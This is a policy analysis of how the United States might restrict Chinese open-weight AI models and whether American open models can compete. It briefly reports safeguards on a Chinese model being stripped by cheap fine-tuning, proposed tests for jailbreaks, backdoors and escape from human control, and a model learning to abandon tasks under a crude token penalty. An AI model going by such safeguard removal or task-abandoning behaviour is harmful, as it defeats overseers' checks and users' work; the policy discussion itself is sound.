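These measures are not a general ban. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to summarise customers' calls. A water company would probably have to keep Qwen out of its pump controls, but not necessarily out of its billing department. The limit on contract work could also affect other work, because a software company with a single federal contract might find it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere than to separate its teams.

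The ban on federal use resembles the one the select committee suggested 19 months earlier. The main change is the emphasis on American alternatives. In April the chairmen criticised Airbnb for choosing a Chinese model, but by November they accepted that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative.

Some recommendations may also affect American suppliers. The committees cite, without confirming it, a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese developers. If the figure is right, Chinese developers openly buy some of the American help they get, and penalties for distillation would not stop these sales.

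### Who wants what

Security officials and their allies in Congress want to act before the models become hard to remove. In the foreword to their report, the chairmen point to Huawei and DJI, whose cheap drones spread through police departments, farms and utilities before Washington restricted new models of foreign-made drones in December 2025. They also worry about what the AI models can do. According to Bot Mutiny, their report says that spending an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Limits on American companies' use of the model would not address that danger.

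CNAS shares many of the security concerns and calls its policy "Test, Standardize, Restrict". Its analysts say going on the offensive against Chinese developers is the most durable answer, an approach that focuses less on what American customers do.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, is more worried about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Chinese models. He wrote in July that the leading closed developers were already "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. The officials who stopped the 2025 proposals also feared the effects of new rules. Kyle Chan, an analyst at Brookings, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. He added that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, so a rule against one group would also affect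 much of the other.

The evidence that closed developers lobby for bans is thin. One anonymous source, described as close to the administration, told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought officials a proposal to ban open-source models. The source did not name the companies, and the article includes no response from any of them. Sacks makes a similar accusation in public, but the posts Axios quotes contain no example of a meeting or proposal.

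OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had taken part in no conversations with the administration about banning Chinese open models. His denial covers only his own involvement. OpenAI is also on the longer list of signatories to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. The letter opposes a ban on open models in general, so OpenAI could still favour restrictions on Chinese developers.

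Anthropic is not among the more than 200 companies and organisations that signed, but that is weak evidence that it wants a ban on open weights. It has called for penalties against companies that distil its models and for tighter chip controls, neither of which amounts to such a ban.

Many of the letter's supporters have commercial reasons to oppose restrictions. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever developed it. Fireworks AI hosts K3 for GitHub, which also signed. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese models. These companies know the practical benefits of open models better than most officials, but they would also bear much of the cost of a ban.

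Members of both parties in Congress support keeping Chinese AI out of government, as the bill from Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi shows. The November recommendations came from two Republican chairmen, who still need other members' support to turn them into law. Any existing bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

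## Could a ban work, in law and in practice?

The federal government could probably stop American companies from selling access to named Chinese models, but it could not recall the copies people already have. A ban on owning or sharing the weights would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. Congress did not have downloadable models in mind when it wrote the existing powers, and most of them would stop only one kind of use.

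### The Entity List covers exports, not downloads

Entity List rules restrict exports to a listed company, but someone who downloads GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face sends nothing to Z.ai. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes the proposal to use these rules against Chinese models as the "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports".

This is why Z.ai's listing has not cut off American access, although Axios suggested a listing would. Posit and Hugging Face have used GLM-5.2 since the listing, and so has Coinbase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

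Z.ai's listing makes it harder for the company to buy American chips, and an American host would need a licence to send Z.ai its own unpublished software for running GLM faster. Some companies may also avoid a listed supplier out of caution. Listing Moonshot would probably matter more, because a big host needs an agreement with Moonshot before offering K3, and the two may need to exchange technical information.

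The only American export rule written specifically for model weights did not cover open models. In January 2025 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule.

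The law is uncertain even for closed models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions the legal basis of the June order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department may have considered it an export to give access to answers that Claude had not yet written, although it has said that potential access does not count as a release of technology.

### Commerce's supply-chain powers

The department's Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme is a more suitable tool. It can prohibit transactions in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, cites two precedents and says the programme could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs.

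In June 2024, Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and its software had deep access to customers' computers. The order also stopped updates, but it did not penalise people who kept using the software. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so users had a strong reason to switch. A copy of GLM-5.2 needs no updates and would still work just as well a year after a similar order.

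Commerce would also have to describe the risk differently than it did for Kaspersky, whose software kept a connection to the company. A model on an American server need not contact China at all, so the department would have to rely on the model's behaviour, such as writing insecure code or being easy to hijack. Test results for such behaviour vary a lot from one Chinese model to another.

The second precedent is the January 2025 rule on connected vehicles, which covers a category of technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for models would save Commerce from issuing a new order for each developer. But carmakers generally know who supplies their parts, while a company that buys a chatbot may not know which model it uses.

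The programme covers only transactions in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. Moonshot clearly has an interest in K3, because the model's licence requires businesses that host it and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Z.ai's interest in a copy of GLM-5.2 is harder to identify, because the MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Courts usually read "interest" broadly, but it is unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's weights.

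### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president freeze foreign property and ban dealings with foreign companies after declaring a national emergency. Sanctions on Moonshot could make it illegal for an American host to pay the company its share of K3 revenue. Representative Bill Huizenga's bill on distillation would have the government consider using both these powers and the Entity List, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The June text of the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (Huizenga, 2026), justifies this on the grounds that American-owned models are essential to economic and national security.

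However, IEEPA does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials" in any format, even indirectly. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. Its examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on the exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

Model weights look a lot like the informational materials that IEEPA exempts, since they are files of numbers that anyone can download. The government could reply that they are working parts of a machine in digital form. The courts have not settled the question, which also matters for Commerce because its ICTS programme gets its authority from IEEPA. An order against paid hosting would be easier to defend than one against downloads, since a host mainly sells computing.

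Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, sees some resemblance to it in more recent proposals.

### Federal purchasing

The government's legal authority is strongest over its own purchases. Schnapper-Casteras, who opposes a ban, agrees that agencies may refuse Chinese models or favour American ones. Kyle Chan told CNBC, in comments quoted by Slashdot, that such purchasing rules could also cover private companies that serve the government.

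Some purchasing rules already cover products bought through suppliers. From June 2026 the Pentagon could no longer contract directly with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties, according to NCUSCR's *U.S. Bars Foreign Access to New Anthropic Model*. Alibaba and Baidu objected publicly after the Pentagon expanded the list. It is unclear whether a free copy of Qwen inside an American contractor's software would count as an Alibaba product.

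Congress went further with Huawei. Since 2020, federal agencies have generally been unable to contract with companies that use Huawei equipment as an essential part of their systems, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government work. A similar rule for Chinese AI models would make many companies choose between using them and winning federal contracts. It would not affect startups that sell only to private customers.

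### Liability for hosts

The executive order that officials drafted in 2025 would have made American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches involving them. But a president cannot create a right for injured customers to sue on his own authority. The White House would have had to impose the rule under an existing power, probably its supply-chain authority, or ask Congress for a law.

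Liability can work as a ban even if the models rarely cause harm. If a host earns $2 million a year from GLM models and sees a 1% annual chance of a breach that would cost it $300 million, its expected loss is $3 million a year, so it would do better to drop the models.

Hosts can currently leave much of this risk with their customers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before offering it. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and makes customers responsible for evaluating them. A liability rule would have to settle who pays when a customer has fine-tuned the model or carelessly given it access to email.

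### One company under each instrument

Suppose an Ohio software company has fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on insurance claims and runs it on an American cloud. The company has no contract with Z.ai and pays it nothing.

| Instrument | Effect on the company | How it could keep using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Almost none, and Z.ai is already on it | Carry on, without sending Z.ai any controlled software or technology |
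| Supply-chain order against hosting | The cloud provider has to stop running the model | Run it on its own server, unless the order also bans use |
| Emergency sanctions on Z.ai | Probably little, though lawyers may worry about Z.ai's copyright | Argue that weights are exempt information |
| Federal purchasing ban | None unless it sells to the government or to a contractor | Give up federal work, or keep the model away from it if the rule allows |
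| Liability for hosts | The provider raises its price, asks the company to cover any losses, or drops GLM | Run it on its own server and bear the risk |
| Safety test required for all models | It can continue if GLM-5.2 passes, but may need a new test for its own version | Pass the test |

The supply-chain order is the most disruptive of these, but its effect depends largely on how the company uses the cloud. If the company calls a fine-tuned GLM through a host's API, the host knows which model it is running and can switch it off. If the company rents only the chips and installs the model itself, the provider may not know which model is running. Enforcing the order would then require cloud companies to inspect their customers' files, which many customers would resist.

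The company would still have its insurance data, so it could fine-tune another model. DoorDash estimates that such a switch could take up to six months. An order with a year's notice would therefore be expensive but manageable for many companies, while one that took effect immediately could shut down working products.

### Are weights speech?

In the 1990s, American rules required a licence to post encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a federal appeals panel in *Bernstein* ruled that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint (censorship before publication). The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger* (2000),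 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may sometimes regulate what the code does.

EFF, the digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional problems. Alan Rozenshtein disagreed in a 2024 Lawfare article, arguing that people read source code to understand one another's ideas, while weights serve only as instructions to a machine. The difference is less absolute than Rozenshtein suggests, because although nobody reads GLM-5.2's 753 billion weights directly, researchers do study weights with software and publish them so that others can check their results.

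Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is also disputed. Another Lawfare article argues that laws on language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if its user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so the answer is hard to see as a message from one person to another. The article still accepts that some laws on models could violate the First Amendment.

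Users may have a claim even if weights are not speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of their source. In a close precedent from 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda, including the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*, until the addressee asked for it. Z.ai has no First Amendment rights in China, but its American users could sue on their own behalf.

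The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025. The justices unanimously upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. They assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and asked whether the law served an important interest without restricting far more speech than necessary. They found that keeping the data of 170 million American users away from China justified the law, and stressed that their decision was narrow.

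That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China. It would be a much weaker argument for banning copies of the model on American servers, which need not send data there. To ban such copies, the government would have to cite the model's security flaws or its political slant. Slant is the riskier argument, because a law aimed at Beijing's version of Tiananmen would punish a viewpoint. Anyone challenging a ban in court could also quote the State Department's complaint about Beijing's narratives.

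In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the status of weights under the First Amendment is unclear, but still recommends building its protections into any licensing system. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required licensing systems to make quick decisions, allow prompt review by a judge and put the burden of proof on the censor.

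### What the government could enforce

Tom's Hardware points out that copies of the weights circulate on public repositories and file-sharing networks, and that a company can run a copy on computers with no internet connection. An individual could also use a VPN to get around a block on DeepSeek's website. In comments quoted by Slashdot, Chan says banning the models is "ultimately impossible" because anyone can get the weights.

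Chan is right about the files, but most large businesses would obey a ban. They have auditors, customers who ask questions and employees who might report them, and few would risk prosecution to save money on summarising support calls. A ban would therefore be more effective against companies like Airbnb than against hackers, who can rent chips abroad or go through a reseller.

The effect of a hosting ban would also depend on the size of the model. K3 needs so many chips that most users depend on a host, so a ban would cut most of them off. A large company could run GLM-5.2 on one server of its own. The small Qwen models that make up most downloads fit on a laptop, so the ban would hardly affect them. That gap matters less because the large models are the ones that worry security officials. Users could still turn to foreign hosts such as Berget AI in Sweden unless the ban also covered their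 services. Tom's Hardware adds that companies could use foreign subsidiaries, though cloud providers' identity checks would make this harder.

Derivatives are harder to trace. An investigator can identify an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, but changing a single weight gives the file a new hash. A fine-tuned model usually stays numerically close to the original, so someone who has both sets of weights can often match them. Outsiders who see only a product's answers have much less evidence, as the Composer 2 case showed. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies conceded in their July open letter opposing a ban on open weights that modified versions are "difficult to trace".

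Distillation removes even the numerical resemblance between two models' weights. If an American company trains a new model on GLM-5.2's answers, the result may contain none of Z.ai's weights, so a law that covered only copied weights would miss it. Extending the law to anything trained on the outputs of Chinese models would catch DeepSeek's Llama-based models and possibly many others whose developers had used a few examples generated by Chinese models. Schnapper-Casteras raises similar questions about Chinese models that American startups have improved and about derivatives hosted in Europe.

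Careful records would help companies that want to comply, but they won't expose a company that hides where its model came from. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends listing every base model, fine-tuned version and adapter, with its source, licence, hash and hosting location.

### Tests as an alternative to a ban

The two Just Security articles both reject an immediate ban and both want tests, but they would test for different things.

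*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before it enters the American market. An industry body supervised by the government could run the tests, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed, or auditors approved by CAISI could do so. Beijing would find it awkward to object, because it already requires foreign and domestic developers to get approval before they offer a model to the Chinese public. MacCarthy also calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but wants their developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

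A common test would be harder for open models to pass, including American ones. A closed model could pass because its developer has put filters around it, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. If GLM-5.3 failed because it is too good at hacking, law-abiding American companies would lose a useful model while hackers kept their copies. The article says regulators could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw, but they could withdraw it only from hosts and sellers.

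*Test, Standardize, Restrict* would have CAISI work with American developers on standards for hijacking, jailbreaks, backdoors and ideological alignment. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and the government could then write them into its contracts, as it did with earlier guidance on protecting sensitive information. Commerce would later use the test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict. The author estimates that CAISI could do the work for $60 million a year.

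Publishing test results quickly would take political will as well as money. The author says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do.

The article also says no Chinese model would come close to passing, which is doubtful at least for hijacking, since none of the known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The proposed test for ideological alignment would also create a legal problem if Commerce used the score to decide what Americans may host, because Commerce would then be restricting models for the views they express. Buyers could use the score to choose a model without raising that problem.

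Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies seeking a ban on Chinese models. He does want mandatory safety testing, partly because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", as quoted in *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The article argues that China hawks and safety advocates are joining forces to take away people's freedom to run models on their own computers. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that Anthropic would leave most open models alone and use unproven accusations of distillation to block the Chinese ones.

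That article would send disputes over copying to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power over imported "articles" does not cover digital files sent over the internet, so the commission probably could not stop a download.

### Controls further up the chain

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The strongest candidate is the supply of chips, which developers need to train a model before they can publish its weights. Kratsios has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and also used clusters in Thailand.

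Commerce's rule on remote access took effect on November 19. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This approach avoids the question of whether weights are speech and does not require anyone to inspect American companies' servers. But it works slowly and affects only future models. Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro by training an existing model further, so a developer with fewer chips can still improve the models it already has.

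Controls on American models can help their Chinese competitors. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and promoted it as a model any company could download and run. Z.ai must have prepared the release before the order, but the order made its sales pitch much stronger.

### What a ban would cost

A ban would deprive startups of low-cost models. In a July letter quoted by the Atlantic Council, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies said that nearly half the founders in a survey used open-weight models in their products. The letter called a ban "a tax on intelligence", because foreign competitors would keep access to every model. The survey counted all open-weight models, so a ban on Chinese models would affect fewer of these founders. Coinbase is a better guide to what a heavy user could lose. Its chief executive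 says that running models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi helped cut its AI spending nearly in half even as its use rose.

Researchers would need an exemption from a ban. Qwen is the most common base for published derivative models, and an American scientist who couldn't download it would struggle to check or build on much of this work. Government testers need the weights too. Universities would still have to work out whether the exemption covered a student who wanted to start a company based on an experiment.

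A ban would also hurt competition. Brookings compares it to the high tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States, which it says have raised prices. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that customers who leave expensive models for free ones have decided the extra quality isn't worth the price. It finds a complaint about unfair trade more plausible. But the usual remedy for unfairly cheap imports is a duty at the border, and a free download has no price to tax and doesn't go through customs.

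Many opponents of a ban have money at stake. Y Combinator invests in startups that use these models, and Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm. Uren, who writes about cybersecurity, opposes a ban on security grounds. Hugging Face needed a Chinese model to investigate its break-in, and a ban would take that option away from future victims.

### The lesson of Huawei and DJI

Supporters of restrictions reply that waiting can cost more. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small telecoms companies replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, then had to add about $3 billion in 2024 to cover the shortfall. Washington restricted DJI's new drones only after police forces and farmers had come to rely on older ones. Sharma sees the same pattern in AI, where free weights lead customers to buy related services.

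Models are usually easier to replace than phone masts. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. New radios and drones also need approval from the Federal Communications Commission before companies can sell them, while models need no such approval. Even with that power over devices, the government used subsidies, purchasing rules and limits on new products, and did not confiscate equipment people already owned. Those measures are closer to the House committees' recommendations than to a ban on using downloaded weights.

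Code is more worrying because if a company replaces a Chinese coding model with Claude, everything the old model wrote stays in its products, including any security flaws. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that a startup's code may later end up with a defence contractor. A ban on the model would not fix that code, and few companies will be able to find it unless they start recording now which model wrote what.

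## Can the United States offer an open-weight alternative?

By early December 2026, the United States had one open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, that came close to the best Chinese model on many tests and cost slightly less to run. American companies may not keep publishing models this good. Amazon and Nvidia can give a model away and still earn money from computing, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving away the product they sell.

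### The American models

OpenAI's gpt-oss was one of the strongest open models for its size when it came out in August 2025. By early October 2026, it ranked 19th in usage among open models on OpenRouter, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). The highest-ranked American model was Nvidia's Nemotron, in sixth place.

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest version of Nemotron, on June 4. Nvidia publishes training data and recipes along with the weights, so Nemotron is closer to true open source than most of its rivals (NVIDIA, 2026). *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that, at release, Ultra scored higher on the Intelligence Index than any other American open model.

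Thinking Machines Lab followed in July with one of the main American alternatives, Inkling, which has 975 billion weights (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). The company was aiming at customers who wanted to adapt a model, not to beat OpenAI on tests. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) adds that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

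In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it distilled from a larger model for use on personal computers, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). On October 15, it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. That model can run on two linked Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A day later, Reflection AI, a New York startup, published the weights of Beam. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had replaced in August.

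Amazon released Ergo on December 1. Customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Europe has an option too. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported that month in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

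The table compares the larger models with two Chinese ones. The AA-Briefcase column gives a chess-style rating for long office tasks, and AutomationBench-AA tests agents on professional work. Amazon (2026) took both sets of scores from public leaderboards run by others.

| Model | Weights in billions (used per token) | Licence | Price per million tokens, input / output | AA-Briefcase | AutomationBench-AA |
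|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 2,800 (104) | Modified MIT for K3 | $2 / $10 | 1672 | 73.3 |
| Ergo | 1,100 (55) | Amazon's own | $1 / $3 | 1615 | 70.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 (17) | Apache 2.0 | – | 1527 | 45.6 |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 744 (40) | MIT for GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | 1498 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | about 1,000 | – | – | 1347 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 (42) | Meta's own | $1.25 / $4.25 | 1281 | 49.7 |
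| Beam | 501 (23) | Apache 2.0 | Not set at launch | 976 | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 (55) | OpenMDW 1.1 | $0.60 / $2.60 | 879 | 3.0 |

Ergo is the only American model ahead of GLM-5.3 on both tests. It is slightly behind K3.1 Pro on AA-Briefcase, where their ratings imply that K3.1 Pro would win about 58% of direct comparisons. Muse Spark Open trails GLM-5.3 on both tests, although Meta called it the most capable American open model when introducing it. Large 4 does better than Muse Spark Open and Beam, so a European company that avoids American and Chinese suppliers gives up less performance than it might expect.

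None of these models replaces the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) made its Intelligence Index harder on October 27. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 3 points behind on the old version.

American licences aren't always more permissive than Chinese ones. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that hosts with revenue above $20 million must negotiate a deal with Meta before they can offer Muse Spark Open. Moonshot sets the same threshold for Kimi K3. Beam and Inkling use the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

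### How good is Ergo?

Amazon tested Ergo on programming tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65% of them, compared with 85% for Opus 5.5 and 59% for K3.1 Pro. It cost a tenth as much as Opus, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Amazon puts Ergo's average cost at $1.41 per task, so Opus would cost about $14. Ergo saves about $12.70 per task but fails on 20 more tasks in every hundred. Opus is therefore cheaper if each failure costs more than about $64 to find and fix, which is less than an hour's pay for many American programmers. Ergo suits work that software can check automatically, but it is a poor bargain when a person has to find the mistakes.

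K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison, but Ergo wins all three of Amazon's internal tests. K3.1 Pro is clearly ahead on two public coding tests, DeepSWE (77.9 to 74.2) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (63.3 to 46.2), and leads by 0.6 points on a third, ProgramBench. Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on tasks like those in the public tests, and Amazon presumably built Ergo with its own kind of work in mind. Such training can't fully explain K3.1 Pro's results, though, because the model also leads on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private.

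Amazon also left DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash out of the comparison. Marshall points out that Reflection left it out of the chart it used to show how few tokens Beam needs. V4.1 Flash is the most used model on OpenRouter and was the best open model on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test that Artificial Analysis ran in October. Amazon's statement that Ergo ranks first or second among open models on coding covers only the models Amazon chose to include.

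Ergo did slightly less well in an outside ranking, the Agent Arena Index, which combines users' experience with records of completed tasks. On December 4, it ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It scored only four points above Inkling 2 Small, but its median cost was just $0.28 per task. The model was three days old, so its position could easily change.

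Ergo's list prices make it look cheaper than it is. It costs half as much as K3.1 Pro for input and 70% less for output, but Amazon found that a task cost only about 10% less with Ergo. Unless Amazon used different prices, Ergo probably uses far more tokens per task than K3.1 Pro.

Reflection tried to solve this problem in Beam by penalising the model during training for every unnecessary token. Its technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a crude penalty teaches a model to give up on the task, since that uses the fewest tokens. To avoid this, Reflection had Beam make more than 100 million attempts at problems over four weeks, using 10,500 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

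Customers who want to run Ergo themselves may have trouble at first. Amazon optimised it for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easily others could run it. According to LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), its size will probably make it difficult to run on a company's own premises. But the smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo* (2026). That fits on one standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, while K3 needs at least two such servers.

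### Why American companies have published less

The United States has the means to build open-weight models. Hedlin cites estimates that it hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity and that it produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, compared with China's 35. The leading American companies chose to keep most of their models closed.

The most obvious reason leading American laboratories don't publish the weights of their best models is revenue. If Anthropic published Claude Opus 5.5, other companies could host it and charge less. A Chinese startup that can't sell its API to American customers gives up much less revenue by publishing. The leading laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). That fear is reasonable, because a rival with the weights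 could generate as many answers as it liked to train its own model, without needing an account that the laboratory could ban.

American companies also face legal limits on learning from one another's models. A Foreign Affairs essay reproduced in QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026) argues that American companies obey terms that forbid distilling rivals' models and Chinese companies don't, which puts American open models at a disadvantage. The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a similar complaint and wants Washington to change its approach to distillation and training data.

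The disadvantage is smaller than the essay suggests, because American companies may train on the answers of Chinese open models whose licences allow it, as Thinking Machines did. Copyright may be a bigger worry, because a company that describes its training data in detail helps authors who want to sue it. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the data documentation for Inkling. Nvidia, however, has published its data.

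The third reason to withhold weights is safety, because a developer can't recall them once they are published. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met its own thresholds for release. Outsiders can't easily tell how often a company that cites safety is also protecting its revenue, because both motives lead it to withhold the weights.

Meta's record shows how quickly a company can change its mind about open weights. After critics alleged that it had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark questions, Meta reorganised its AI laboratories and made its next model, Muse Spark, closed. *Life After Llama* describes the concern among developers who had built on Llama. In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing for American open models and asking Washington to support them, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).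 Two months later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a decision that Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) describes as a conditional reversal. Developers who had relied on Llama would have reason to wait and see whether Meta releases the weights of its next model.

### Who pays for a model that is free?

Nvidia has the simplest business reason to release open-weight models. It sells chips to whoever runs them, so a free model can pay for itself if it leads people to use more AI. But Nvidia earns just as much when a customer runs Qwen on the same chips, so it has much less reason to spend what it would take to beat the Chinese models, unless it expects their users to switch to Huawei's chips.

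Amazon rents out servers and sells access to Ergo on its cloud. Other hosts can offer Ergo too, but Amazon designed the model together with a new system of its own chips, which should let it run Ergo more cheaply than they can. It can also save money by using Ergo in its own businesses, from retail to chip design, even if no outside customer pays for it. This looks like the most durable of the business models, but it makes the best American open model depend on one cloud company's plans.

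Reflection is a startup with no chips or cloud services to sell. It has signed computing deals worth $7.3 billion with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, and investors value it at $25 billion. Even if it earned $1 of profit per million tokens, a generous assumption when Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens, it would have to process 7,300 trillion tokens to cover those deals. That equals about 35 weeks of OpenRouter's total traffic at the November rate. Beam's licence also lets other hosts sell the model without paying Reflection. Reflection is counting on government and business customers who will pay for more than tokens, and it has agreements to supply the Energy Department and the Pentagon.

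Thinking Machines instead charges for fine-tuning through its Tinker service. It can earn that income without having the best model, since Tinker has also offered Qwen. Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Google has the same advantage.

The companies that can best afford to publish open models make their money elsewhere. Because these models are an expense for them, a new chief executive or a bad year could lead them to stop publishing.

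### Would the proposals work?

Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which Washington would publish criteria for performance and safety and promise to pay American developers who later deliver open models that meet them. The government would take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks the promise would help startups raise money from private investors, who are wary of companies that give their product away, and that the program would cost tens of billions of dollars.

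The standard would be hard to set. If the government had promised in July to pay for a model as good as GLM-5.2, Beam might have qualified in October, but GLM-5.3 had been out for two months by then. The criteria would have to follow the best Chinese model at the time of delivery, which would make the reward less certain and so less useful for raising money. The government might also pay for models that companies would have published anyway, since Amazon and Meta released theirs without any such promise.

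Public computing would reach startups and universities before they had a model to sell. The House committees recommended access to federal computing, and the Energy Department already promotes open models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. But a federal programme would have had to reserve 10,500 top chips for four weeks to supply the reinforcement learning for Beam alone.

Hedlin also wants agencies that need to customise a model or run it themselves to prefer American open models over closed ones. This would give American developers more users but not necessarily more income, because an agency with its own servers can download Beam for free. Reflection would earn money only if the government also bought hosting, support or custom training from it, so purchasing contracts would have to include those services if the aim is to fund the next model.

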